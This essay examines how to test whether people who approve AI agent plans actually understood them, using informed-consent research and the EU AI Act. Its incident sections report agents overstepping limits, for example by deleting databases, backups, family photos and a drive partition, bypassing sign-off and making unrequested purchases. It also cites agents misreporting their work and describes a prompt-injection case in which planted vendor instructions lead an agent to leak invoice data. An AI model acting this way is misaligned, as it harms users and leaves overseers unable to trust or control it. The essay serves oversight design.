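# Measuring whether people understood the AI agent plans they approved

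## What an approval records and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or a database. Many agents stop at certain points and wait for a person's consent before they continue. Companies and lawmakers present these stops as a safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. When the person clicks "approve", the software can record the click, but that record doesn't show whether the person knew what would happen next. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that companies rarely ask whether effective oversight is possible in a given system.

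### Agents, approvers and two kinds of request

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) breaks an agent into parts. A language model proposes the next step. The surrounding software, or harness, passes that proposal to a tool, holds the passwords and applies the rules on when to ask a person. The environment is whatever the tools can change, such as a company's customer database. The delegator is the person or institution that sets the goal and lends the agent its authority.

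The approver is the person whose consent the agent needs, and is not always the delegator. For example, an employee may approve steps in a task that a manager set without knowing which outcomes the manager would refuse. The task may also affect people who neither delegated it nor approved its steps.

Agents request consent either through a permission prompt, which covers one action, such as running a command, or through a plan approval, which covers a whole sequence of intended steps before they start. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses both. In Manual mode, it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, it explores, writes a plan and asks how to proceed. The user can approve the plan and let the agent continue in "auto mode", where a second model reviews actions in the user's place; approve it and check each edit by hand; or tell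 the agent to keep planning. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar arrangement, in which the agent drafts a plan for approval before it edits anything.

One click on a plan can stand in for dozens of later prompts. Prompts have the opposite weakness, because each covers so little. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. An approver who sees only that request cannot spot the problem, which arose several steps earlier.

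### An invented example

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. An agent working for a software company offers to "archive and remove 1,200 inactive accounts". Its plan has five steps:

1. List all accounts with no login for 24 months.
2. Export them to a file.
3. Delete them from the live database.
4. Email the owners.
5. Report the savings.

The plan omits two facts. Forty of the 1,200 accounts belong to paying customers who use the company's service only through their own programs and never log in. The company also keeps backups for only seven days, so after a week anything missing from the export file is gone.

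Real agents have made mistakes of this kind. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In one, a user asked the agent to archive files and it deleted them. Among the reports of actual or demonstrated harm where the chance of recovery was known, 40 per cent involved data or secrets that nobody could get back. People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a near miss, so that share probably overstates how often agent errors are permanent. Still, the reports show that approvers cannot count on being able to undo an agent's mistakes.

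### What the software stores

Claude Code can export a log of events to an employer's monitoring system. According to Anthropic's documentation, the event for each permission decision includes the time, the name of the tool, the word "accept" or "reject", and a code for the source of the decision. The codes distinguish a one-time yes from "don't ask again", and a no from a prompt that the user dismissed. Another code marks decisions that came from a setting, without a prompt. The event omits the text of the command unless an administrator turns on logging for it. When a user leaves plan mode, the software logs the old mode, the new mode and what triggered the change.

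Other products keep much the same record. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office tasks, exports a decision event of this type. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists an event for its programming agent, Codex, that records "approved" or "denied" and whether the user or a configuration decided. Codex exports nothing until someone turns the feature on. Some set-ups also record how long a prompt waited for an answer, a field that the monitoring company Fiddler lists for Claude Code.

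In sessions that run without the interactive terminal, Claude Code logs the same code for a permanent user approval when a person chooses that option and whenever a later action matches the rule saved by that choice. An auditor who counts each of these events as a click will overcount the decisions people made.

Suppose the approver in the invented example accepts the plan and picks auto mode. The log would contain a switch out of plan mode, then a series of accepted actions attributed to configuration. It would not record what the approver expected to happen to the forty customers. Yet organisations use such logs as evidence. OpenAI gives approval decisions to its own security reviewers and notes that companies can collect the same logs in compliance systems.

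### Two senses of consent

Doctors faced this problem earlier with signed consent forms. The standard analysis, *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986), argues that people use "informed consent" to mean two different things.

A patient gives an autonomous authorisation when he or she intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. This takes more than going along with something. For example, a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not authorised it. Someone who authorises an act takes on responsibility for it and gives another party the right to carry it out, and must understand that they are doing so.

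The other is effective consent, which is any consent obtained by a procedure that satisfies the institution's rules. The rules may require a signature, a witness or a waiting period. They mostly govern the conduct of whoever seeks the consent, since that is what an institution can monitor.

Autonomous authorisation and legally valid consent can each occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a nineteen-year-old who, after long discussion, agrees to give her twin sister a kidney in a state where the age of consent for surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation autonomously, but her consent has no legal effect. Their example of the reverse is a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even when the actual patient did not.

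An entry of "accept" in an agent's log is effective consent because it satisfies the harness's rule that somebody with access pressed the key. Whether it is also an authorisation depends on facts about the person that the software never collected. Faden and Beauchamp would still judge consent rules by this stricter standard. Other things being equal, they prefer one set of rules to another if it yields more autonomous authorisations, blocks fewer of them on formal grounds, and lets through fewer consents that meet the rules without being autonomous. For agents, that last group consists of approvals that look fine in the log but were given without understanding. Comparing two approval screens in this way therefore requires measuring understanding.

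Faden and Beauchamp confine the term "informed consent" to medical care and research. They concede that one could stretch it to any substantially autonomous authorisation, even "hiring an agent" (meaning a person), but deny that it has ever meant this in the important documents on the subject. Extending it to software agents is therefore an analogy, which carries over the distinction but not the medical duties. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (Miller and Wertheimer, 2011) raises a deeper objection. It rejects the view that consent in clinical research is valid only as an autonomous authorisation, and proposes to assess it as a fair transaction. On such an account, an approver might give binding consent to a plan they understood poorly, provided the other side behaved properly. That could settle who is to blame for the deleted accounts, but it would not help the forty customers.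 Companies also use approvals to catch mistakes, and a person who does not know what a plan will do can catch its mistakes only by luck.

The approver's authority is limited in any case. Faden and Beauchamp describe authorising as lending whatever right or power one holds. The approver can lend the company's control over its database, but may not have the right to consent for its customers. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) leaves open whose consent should govern an agent's effects on people who never dealt with it.

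### Three levels of understanding

"Understanding a plan" can mean at least three things, each more demanding than the one before:

1. Knowing what the plan says.
2. Predicting what the plan will do.
3. Judging whether that result is acceptable.

An approver might recite all five steps of the account clean-up, including the 24-month rule, and still expect only abandoned accounts to disappear. They may not realize that "no login" can describe a customer whose software connects every night. Zhong and colleagues describe the same problem with single commands. An agent asks to run a routine build command on a project that contains a malicious component. The build silently reads the user's private login key and changes the command-line settings. Reading the prompt more slowly would not have helped, because it shows the command but not its effects.

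Programmers seem to assume habitually that an agent will do what its plan says. Drawing on Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. This will often be a sensible shortcut, but it fails when the plan leaves something out or the agent departs from it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one programmer described approving an action expecting one thing and then watching the agent do another.

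An approver can also predict a plan's effects correctly and still judge it badly. A database engineer might see at once that a plan will cut off forty active connections, and approve it because she assumes the sales team has agreed to drop those customers. Her prediction is right, but she lacks a fact about what the company wants. A sales manager who would never agree to cut off a paying customer might approve the same plan because he does not see that it does so.

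Not every approver has to go through the levels in order, either. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a physician who becomes a patient may give well-informed consent without any disclosure. Likewise, whoever designed the customer database might foresee the trouble from the plan's title alone. That person would lose marks on a test of whether people remember the plan's wording.

### Trust, attention, agreement and competence

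Several states of mind besides understanding lead people to click "approve", and researchers can easily measure one of them and report it as understanding.

Trust is the readiness to rely on the agent. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57 per cent of the respondents asked about permissions were more likely to grant a request when they trusted the tool or its maker because of experience or reputation. Such trust can be reasonable, but people often rely on it instead of understanding the request. One interviewee distinguished between the two, saying of a trusted tool, "that doesn't mean it does what it claims to".

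Understanding usually requires attention, but attention is not enough. Someone can study the build command above for five minutes without learning anything about the stolen key.

A person's decision to approve or reject a plan shows whether they agree with it, but not how much of it they understood. One approver may fully understand the deletion and want it, perhaps because the forty contracts really have ended. Another may reject it after misreading it.

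Faden and Beauchamp describe competence as the ability to perform a particular task. It comes in degrees and can vary from day to day. A senior administrator who is competent to assess a deletion plan may still not understand the one they approve, for example if they review it late in the day with a release due. Job titles and training certificates are evidence of competence, but they don't show that someone understood a specific plan.

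People's confidence that they understand an agent is also a poor measure of whether they understood a plan they approved. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73 per cent of 115 software practitioners believed they fully understood how their agents behave. In 18 earlier interviews, almost half of the participants described their understanding as partial or absent. The two groups answered in different formats, so the results are not directly comparable, and neither figure comes from a test of anyone's knowledge of an actual plan.

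### Why an approval rate cannot show understanding

The simplest statistic from the log is the share of requests that people approve, such as the 93 per cent that Salerno and colleagues cite for permission prompts in Claude Code. A high share is consistent with both a critic's view that people are rubber-stamping requests and the vendor's view that the agent is well behaved.

Let *p* be the share of plans that an approver ought to reject. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of those bad plans that the approver does reject, and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of sound plans that he or she rejects by mistake. The approval rate *A* is then

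*A* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *c*).

If every plan is sound, *p* is zero and *c* drops out of the formula. An approver who reads each plan carefully and finds nothing wrong then has the same approval rate, 100 per cent, as one who approves every plan without reading it.

Even when some plans are bad, the approval rate does not show whether an approver can tell them from good ones. If one plan in ten is bad, an approver who rejects all the bad plans and no others approves 90 per cent. An approver who rejects one plan in ten at random also approves 90 per cent, but lets through nine-tenths of the bad ones. The log gives only the approval rate, *A*, which depends on three unknowns: the share of plans that are bad, the share of bad plans the approver rejects, and the share of good plans the approver rejects.

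Hossain and colleagues could measure approvals of sound and unsafe requests separately because they had written the requests and knew which ones broke the user's rules. With an ordinary prompt, participants approved 110 of 120 sound requests and 66 of 120 unsafe ones. With the best of the study's four interfaces, unsafe approvals fell to 29 of 120. Only 20 volunteers used each interface, so these rates are rough. If they held in an office where one request in a hundred is unsafe, cutting unsafe approvals from 55 to 24 per cent would lower the overall approval rate by about 0.3 of a percentage point, too small a change to notice on a dashboard.

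Trends in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. A rate that rises over six months may mean that the agent has improved and *p* has fallen, or that the approvers are tired. A third of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues asked said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and the researchers warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. To tell fatigue from a better agent, someone has to find out independently which plans were bad and what the approvers thought those plans would do.

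## Deciding what the approver has to understand

To assess whether an approver understood a plan, an assessor needs an answer key, which is a list of the facts the approver should know. The assessor draws these facts from what the plan would actually do, even if the agent described it differently. Medicine has long experience with such lists because courts have had to decide which missing facts invalidate a patient's consent.

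### What doctors must tell patients

Before treating someone, a doctor normally has to explain what the treatment is, its purpose, its risks and the alternatives, including doing nothing. No doctor can mention every risk, so courts need a rule for which ones must be disclosed. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington considered the case of a nineteen-year-old who developed paralysis after a back operation and whose surgeon had not told him of the roughly one per cent risk of it. The court held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding. Doctors need not mention dangers that most people know about or that the patient has already discovered.

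This test carries over to agents fairly well if we ask whether a reasonable person with the approver's responsibilities would attach significance to the fact. In the invented account clean-up, that person would clearly care about the forty paying customers but not about the name of the export file.

Under English law, a patient's consent is real if the patient knew in broad terms what the procedure was (*Chatterton v Gerson*, 1981). If the doctor failed to explain the risks, the patient may sue for negligence, but the consent is still valid. An answer key can likewise separate facts that void the approval if the approver didn't know them from facts that only count against it. But the courts' standard is too lenient for agent plans, because an approver can know in broad terms that a plan deletes old accounts and still miss what matters about it.

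### Four abilities

Disclosure concerns what the doctor says. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso looked at the patient instead. Their *Assessing Patients' Capacities to Consent to Treatment* (1988) distinguishes four abilities:

- **Expressing a choice:** stating a decision and keeping to it long enough for others to act on it.
- **Understanding:** grasping the information about the treatment.
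- **Appreciation:** recognising that the information applies to one's own situation.
- **Reasoning:** comparing the options and their consequences in the light of one's own aims.

Appreciation is the least obvious of these. A patient may accurately repeat that her doctor has diagnosed gangrene, yet insist that her foot is only dirty. Similarly, an engineer may be able to explain every step of an agent's deletion plan but wrongly think that the agent is connected to the test database.

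Clicking "approve" expresses a choice but gives no evidence of understanding, appreciation or reasoning. An answer key can cover understanding and appreciation, because questions about what the plan does, and to which system, have right answers. Reasoning is harder to score, because two managers can weigh the same facts sensibly and decide differently. A key can at most check that the approver knew there was an alternative to weigh. Appelbaum and Grisso were writing about whether a patient is competent to decide at all, but their categories also help sort the ways a competent person can fail to grasp a particular plan.

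### What belongs on the list

The medical elements translate into seven kinds of fact about a plan. The nature of a treatment corresponds to the objects the plan affects and the permissions it uses. Risks correspond to side effects and changes nobody can undo. Alternatives stay as they are. For purpose, the approver needs to know what the agent assumed, because the agent infers its purpose from a short instruction and may infer it wrongly. The approver should also be able to state the limits of the approval, just as consent to one operation does not allow a surgeon to perform another.

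Research on agents supports much the same list. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists what an agent has to convey to its user: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it caused and whether it achieved the goal. The paper includes questions that an approver could reasonably ask of any plan, such as whether the agent can make permanent changes and whether someone can interrupt it without side effects. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues based their list on the literature and their own experience of building agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers failures in actual use, sorting 695 incidents from two public databases into twelve types.

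In several of those incidents, the harm depended on which **objects** the agent acted on or what its **permissions** allowed. A user who asked Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about fifteen years of family photographs disappeared. The approver needed to know which files "clean up the desktop" covered. In another case, a coding agent used an access token issued for managing internet domains to delete a company's database and all its volume-level backups in roughly nine seconds. The token also allowed its holder to destroy production data, so knowing its official purpose would have misled an approver about what the agent could do.

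**Side effects** often fall on people outside the exchange. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a gym's waiting list while exploring the booking system, and could not restore the member's place when its user asked. **Irreversibility** should be a separate item because it can depend on a technical detail that is easy to miss. While clearing a single project's cache, Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

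A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs and discovered its **assumption** that it could also buy them when it bought a dozen for about $31. Bansal and colleagues imagine a shopping agent that picks an expensive part because the cheaper one is incompatible with what the user needs. Unless the user knows about the rejected **alternative**, they can't tell whether the choice was sound or wasteful. The approver also has to understand the **limits** of an approval. At Amazon, the Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was given a bug to fix. It bypassed the usual two-person sign-off, decided to delete and recreate the environment, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

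These cases justify including the items on the list, but they don't show how much weight each should get. Wang and colleagues coded 261 of the 695 incidents as an agent going beyond what the user thought they had delegated, and 42 as damage without effective repair. Those figures reflect what journalists and volunteers chose to report, and about two-thirds of the incidents involved systems that kept the user involved at every turn, many of them chatbots. Neither database records whether the agent had to pass a checkpoint, so the incidents can't show what approvers typically miss.

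A key should stay short. Bansal and colleagues give the example of an agent that floods its user with updates about social media posts, so that the user overlooks the important one, about a post the agent has moved to coincide with a sensitive industry event. *Canterbury*'s exemption for what people already know helps shorten the key. For example, a database engineer doesn't need an item stating that deletion removes records.

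### Finding out what the plan would really do

An assessor who writes the answer key from the agent's own description will copy its omissions. In the account clean-up, that key would leave out the forty customers. The description may also be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents misrepresent what their tools returned, give reasons that did not drive their actions and write reports that conceal failures. Having a second model check the plan does not solve these problems if it reads only the same text.

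The easiest independent method is a dry run, which selects the objects the plan would change but doesn't change them. The assessor runs the query from step 1, gets the 1,200 account numbers and matches them against the billing records, which identifies the forty paying customers within minutes. Because a dry run leaves the objects unchanged, it shows little about the consequences of the plan.

To find a plan's consequences, the assessor can run it in a copy of the system and compare the copy before and after. If a test program is connected to one of the forty accounts, the assessor will see it stop working at step 3. The assessor must cut the copy off from the outside world first, or step 4 will send real emails. A copy also leaves things out. It may have no live traffic and no connections to partner companies, and its backup schedule may differ from the real one.

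One run may not reveal every harmful effect. Bansal and colleagues point out that even when a model's outputs are deterministic, an agent can take different actions on different runs as its surroundings change. If a harmful effect occurs in a share *q* of runs, the chance of missing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Ten runs have a 35 per cent chance of missing an effect that occurs in one run in ten, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Effects that appear in only some runs belong on the key as possibilities.

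Some facts come only from people. The backup administrator knows about the seven-day limit, and the sales team knows which contracts are still running. Experts can also disagree about which facts matter, so two of them should draft the key separately and compare. Wang and colleagues checked their own categories in this way, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts what chance would produce:

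κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share to expect by chance. Two experts who agree on 16 of 20 candidate facts, when chance alone would give 10, have a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. The two coders in the incident study reached between 0.74 and 0.93 on the failure types, after more than sixteen rounds of revising the definitions. A company will not spend that effort on each plan, but it could on a template for each kind of plan.

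### A key for the account clean-up

The table applies all this to the invented example. It assumes that the agent's database access lets it delete any account.

| Kind of fact | What the approver should know | How the assessor establishes it | Void if missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | The 1,200 accounts include 40 that belong to paying customers | Dry run matched to billing records | Yes |
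| Side effects | Those customers' programs stop working at step 3, before step 4 tells anyone | Execution in a copy | Yes |
| What nobody can undo | After seven days the backups are gone and only the export file remains | Backup administrator | Yes |
| Permissions | The agent can delete any account, including active ones | Check of its access rights | No |
| Assumptions | The agent treats "no login" as "no use" | Comparison of login and connection records | No |
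| Alternatives | The company could suspend the accounts for a month before deleting them | Database engineer | No |
| Limits | The approval covers the accounts on today's list, and neither later ones nor deletion of the export file | Terms of the approval | No |

A fact gets a "yes" if a reasonable approver who learned it would probably reject the plan or attach a condition, and if the company could not easily repair the result of the approver not knowing it. The excessive access right fails the second condition because an administrator can narrow it at any time. The mistaken assumption about logins explains the trouble, but an approver who knows about the forty customers and their programs can decide well without it.

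"Void" here refers to an organisation's rule and has no legal force. Under the rule, the company should not treat the click as an authorisation, and should explain the fact the approver missed and ask again. The rule also excludes a simple pass mark, because an approver who misses only the seven-day limit gets six items out of seven, or 86 per cent, without understanding that the deletion becomes permanent.

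### When the plan changes or has no right answer

An answer key describes the plan as it stood at approval, but agents don't always follow the plan. Bansal and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an agent that has to gather data from a website, fails to navigate it, and starts filing a freedom of information request instead. Even when an agent follows the plan, the facts may have changed since approval. If the manager approves the clean-up on Friday and the agent starts on Monday, more accounts will have passed the 24-month mark, perhaps including another paying customer's.

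A workable rule is that an approval lasts as long as every item on its key stays true. Adding a forty-first customer would require a new approval, but changing the order in which the agent exports the accounts would not. The company can prevent some of the changes that would require a new approval by locking the list of account numbers when the manager approves the plan.

An assessor should also look for decisions that the plan leaves to the agent. For example, the five steps do not cover what the agent should do if the export fails for some accounts. If the agent deletes those accounts anyway, their data will be gone within a week. The assessor can cause this failure in a copy of the system by filling the disk during step 2, then add the result to the answer key.

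Other tasks have no single correct result. Mitchell and colleagues note that overseers of generative systems often have to evaluate long texts or code without a correct answer. Bansal and colleagues' examples include a literature review and a corporate event. Much of the plan for such a task is still factual. For the event, the answer key can include the total cost, which deposits the company would lose by cancelling, and whether the agent has booked transport for out-of-town guests. For the review, it can include which databases the agent will search and whether it will read whole papers or only abstracts.

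The answer key should leave out whether the venue is pleasant or the review insightful, and any point on which qualified experts disagree. Approvers may also change their own idea of a good result once they see one. This restriction makes a perfect score on an open-ended task weaker evidence, because it shows that the approver knew what they were committing the company to but not whether they judged it well.

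### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, and Article 14 is its provision on human oversight. It covers only high-risk systems, a class that includes AI used for hiring and AI built into certain regulated products. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things:

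- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

"Enabled" describes an opportunity to understand. A provider could supply clear instructions and a good interface, and the overseer could still approve everything unread. The understanding the article covers is mostly of the system in general. Its duty on interpreting output comes closest to covering an individual plan, if a plan counts as output. No paragraph mentions a test, score or record of what the overseer understood. The strictest provision, for remote biometric identification, forbids action on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions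 for police and border authorities. That adds a second confirmation but no evidence of what either person understood.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, companies that use high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Neither duty requires evidence that the overseer understood a particular output.

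None of these oversight duties applies yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, citing delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The 2026 regulation also softened a duty that already applies. Employers previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy", but now must take measures to support its development.

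The account clean-up would probably fall outside Article 14 even after 2027, because deleting dormant accounts at a software company is not one of the listed high-risk uses. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk, so a firm whose agent is covered cannot avoid Article 14 by adding an approver.

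The 2026 amendment provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, among others, which may set more detailed requirements. European standards bodies are also drafting a standard on human oversight that may do the same. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the standard as aimed mainly at organisations that put AI systems on the market. Public comment on the draft ran until 7 October 2026, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) entry from DIN, the German standards institute. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, has already issued practical recommendations.

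Until such texts settle the matter, a regulator who wants proof of understanding would have to rely on the word "effectively" in Article 14's opening paragraph. The regulator's argument would be strongest against a provider whose own tests showed that overseers regularly miss the irreversible step, so providers have some reason not to run those tests.

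## Asking approvers what they understood

An assessor with an answer key can find out what an approver knew by turning the items on the key into questions. The approver answers them after the decision but before the agent starts work, and the assessor marks the answers against the key. Researchers have tested people on medical consent forms in much this way since at least 1969. Their results give a rough idea of what scores to expect and how a badly designed test can inflate them.

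### What people knew about the trials they had joined

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies, mostly of people who had agreed to join a clinical trial or whose parents had agreed for them. The table shows the share who understood each point.

| What participants had to know | Share who understood | 95% confidence interval |
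|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8 |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3 |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7 |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4 |
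| The trial compared treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5 |
| The treatment might not help them | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2 |
| The name of at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0 |
| What a placebo (dummy treatment) was | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6 |
| Chance decided who got which treatment | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7 |

Participants understood their rights better than they understood how the trial worked. More of them knew that the trial had risks than could name one. An approver may likewise know that a plan carries some risk without being able to say what could go wrong. Scores did not improve significantly on any point over thirty years, but Tam and colleagues say their analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect a change.

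Results varied widely between the studies behind these averages. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies whose questionnaires were available. The share of participants who understood randomisation ranged from 10 per cent in one study to 96 per cent in another. Some of this variation comes from differences between the people tested. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85 per cent of urban participants but only 21 per cent of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* reports that, in a malnutrition survey in western Ethiopia, 27 per cent of participants knew they could withdraw and 26 per cent knew that the survey was research. The questions and the timing also differed between studies, so a company can't treat the 75 per cent in the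 table as a normal score for its approvers.

A newer analysis, *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), reports more extreme figures that are hard to believe. It puts understanding of confidentiality at 97.5 per cent and of placebos at 4.8 per cent. When Wu and colleagues divide the studies into three groups by how developed the country was, understanding of confidentiality is 51, 63 and 89 per cent, and understanding of placebos is 25, 43 and 64 per cent. An overall average should lie between the averages of its parts, but both overall figures fall outside these ranges. A few studies with extreme results and very small margins of error probably dominated the overall calculation, so the earlier figures are safer to cite.

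### Why separate scores flatter

Every figure in the table concerns one fact at a time, but an approver needs several facts at once. Suppose a test covers five facts and 75 per cent of people get each one right. If the answers are independent, so that knowing one fact makes nobody likelier to know another, the share who know all five is

0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24.

If 75 per cent of approvers understand each of five facts about a plan, and understanding one fact is independent of understanding the others, about a quarter of approvers understand all five. In practice, people who know one fact are often more likely to know the next, which raises that share. It could be as high as 75 per cent if the same people know everything, or as low as zero if the 25 per cent who miss each fact are spread so that everyone misses at least one.

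The same thing can happen when the average is high. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) gave 275 Romanian adults a consent text for an imaginary diagnostic procedure and asked them eight multiple-choice questions. The average score was 6.81 out of 8, or 85 per cent, and the share who answered correctly ranged from 65 to 95 per cent across the questions. If the answers were independent, 26 per cent of participants would have had a perfect score, which is the product of the eight shares.

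The answer key for the account clean-up has three items that void the approval if the approver missed any of them. If 80 per cent of a group of approvers know each item, the share who know all three could be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent. An assessor with the individual answer sheets should count those people directly, which requires no assumptions about independence or anything else, and report that number first.

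### Feeling informed

Consent researchers have often compared people's ratings of their own understanding with their test results, and the two agree poorly. Asking approvers whether they understood the plan would take much less work than testing them, but their answers may be similarly unreliable.

One common instrument for this is the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC), which cancer researchers in Boston published in 2001. The first part tests participants' knowledge of a clinical trial with 20 questions, and the second asks them to rate their own understanding of 14 aspects of the trial from 1 to 5. Each part gives a score out of 100. When the developers sent it to patients who had just joined cancer trials, 207 replied. Their average test score was 78 and their median self-rating was 89. The correlation between the two was only 0.25, so self-ratings predicted test scores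 poorly. Ratings by the doctors and other staff who had obtained the consent were hardly better. A manager's impression that an approver understood a plan may be just as unreliable.

Later studies also found that people's ratings of their own understanding differed from their test scores. In *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants’ experiences*, Atal, Dunne and colleagues (2018) gave the QuIC to 15 pregnant women in an Irish diabetes trial. The women scored 72 on the test but rated their understanding at 92. In an Argentine study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe, 51 per cent of patients rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14 per cent scored high. Tănase and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between self-ratings and test scores.

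The gaps between the two averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the scales measure different things. On the QuIC, a patient who rates every aspect 4 out of 5 scores 75, but that need not correspond to 75 on a knowledge test. A harder test would have widened the gap even if the patients understood just as much. This problem doesn't affect the low correlations or a randomised trial in which self-ratings did not reflect a real difference.

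In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) asked 334 American adults to imagine joining a stroke-prevention study and gave each of them one of three consent forms. The original was 21 pages long, a rewritten version 14 and a summary three. On a 14-question test, readers of the rewritten version averaged 79 per cent, against 66 per cent for the original and 69 per cent for the summary. But 93 per cent of those who read the original said they felt well informed or very well informed, compared with 96 per cent in each of the other groups, a difference small enough to be chance. If a software company compared two approval screens by asking users how well informed they felt, it could miss an improvement in understanding of this size.

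People's decisions are also a poor guide to how well they understood. In the Romanian study, people who would sign the form, people who would not, and people who said it depended all had similar scores.

### Reciting a fact and applying it

Somebody who has misunderstood can also get full marks on a test. In 1982, Appelbaum and two colleagues described psychiatric patients who had joined research and assumed that every part of it served their own treatment. They named this the therapeutic misconception. A patient might correctly say that chance decides who gets which drug, and still believe that her doctor will make sure she gets the one that suits her. In terms of Appelbaum and Grisso's four abilities, she understands the information but doesn't appreciate that it applies to her. She can correctly answer "How does the trial assign treatments?", but asking "How will your own treatment be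 chosen?" might reveal her mistake.

In the first large QuIC survey, nearly all of the patients (202 of 204) knew that they could have refused to join, yet 70 per cent did not recognise that the treatment was unproven. Tam and colleagues found that participants in the earliest trials of a drug, which test its safety and dose, were more likely than participants in other trials to understand the risks, but also more likely to have therapeutic misconceptions. Their comparisons involve different studies and different patients, so they are only suggestive. Still, a good score on risks doesn't guarantee that someone understands what they are part of.

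Approvers can make a similar mistake by assuming that the agent looks after the company's interests at every step and would never affect a paying customer. To detect this assumption, the assessor has to describe a particular account and ask the approver what will happen to it.

### Options or own words

Multiple-choice questions are quick to mark, but the options help the person answering. Tam and colleagues found that participants scored lower on open questions than on closed ones when asked about a study's purpose, its voluntary nature and their freedom to withdraw, and when asked to name a risk. A list of options can remind people of something they would not have thought of themselves, and with an agent plan, the assessor often needs to know whether they had thought of it. For example, the option "paying customers lose their connection" would alert an approver who had not considered customers.

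Options also let people guess. Suppose a share *s* of a group knows the answer and the rest choose at random among *k* options. The share *p* who get it right is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*. Solving for *s* gives the usual correction for guessing:

*s* = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

If 70 per cent of approvers answer a four-option question correctly, the figure corrected for guessing is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60 per cent. For a true-or-false question, it is 40 per cent.

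The correction assumes that people either know the answer or guess blindly. An approver who can rule out two of four options has an even chance of being right, so the corrected score is still too high. A tempting wrong answer can make it too low. If most of those who don't know about the forty customers choose "only abandoned accounts disappear", fewer than a quarter of them will pick the right answer by luck, and the formula subtracts too much. The correction also works only for groups, so it can't show which approver guessed.

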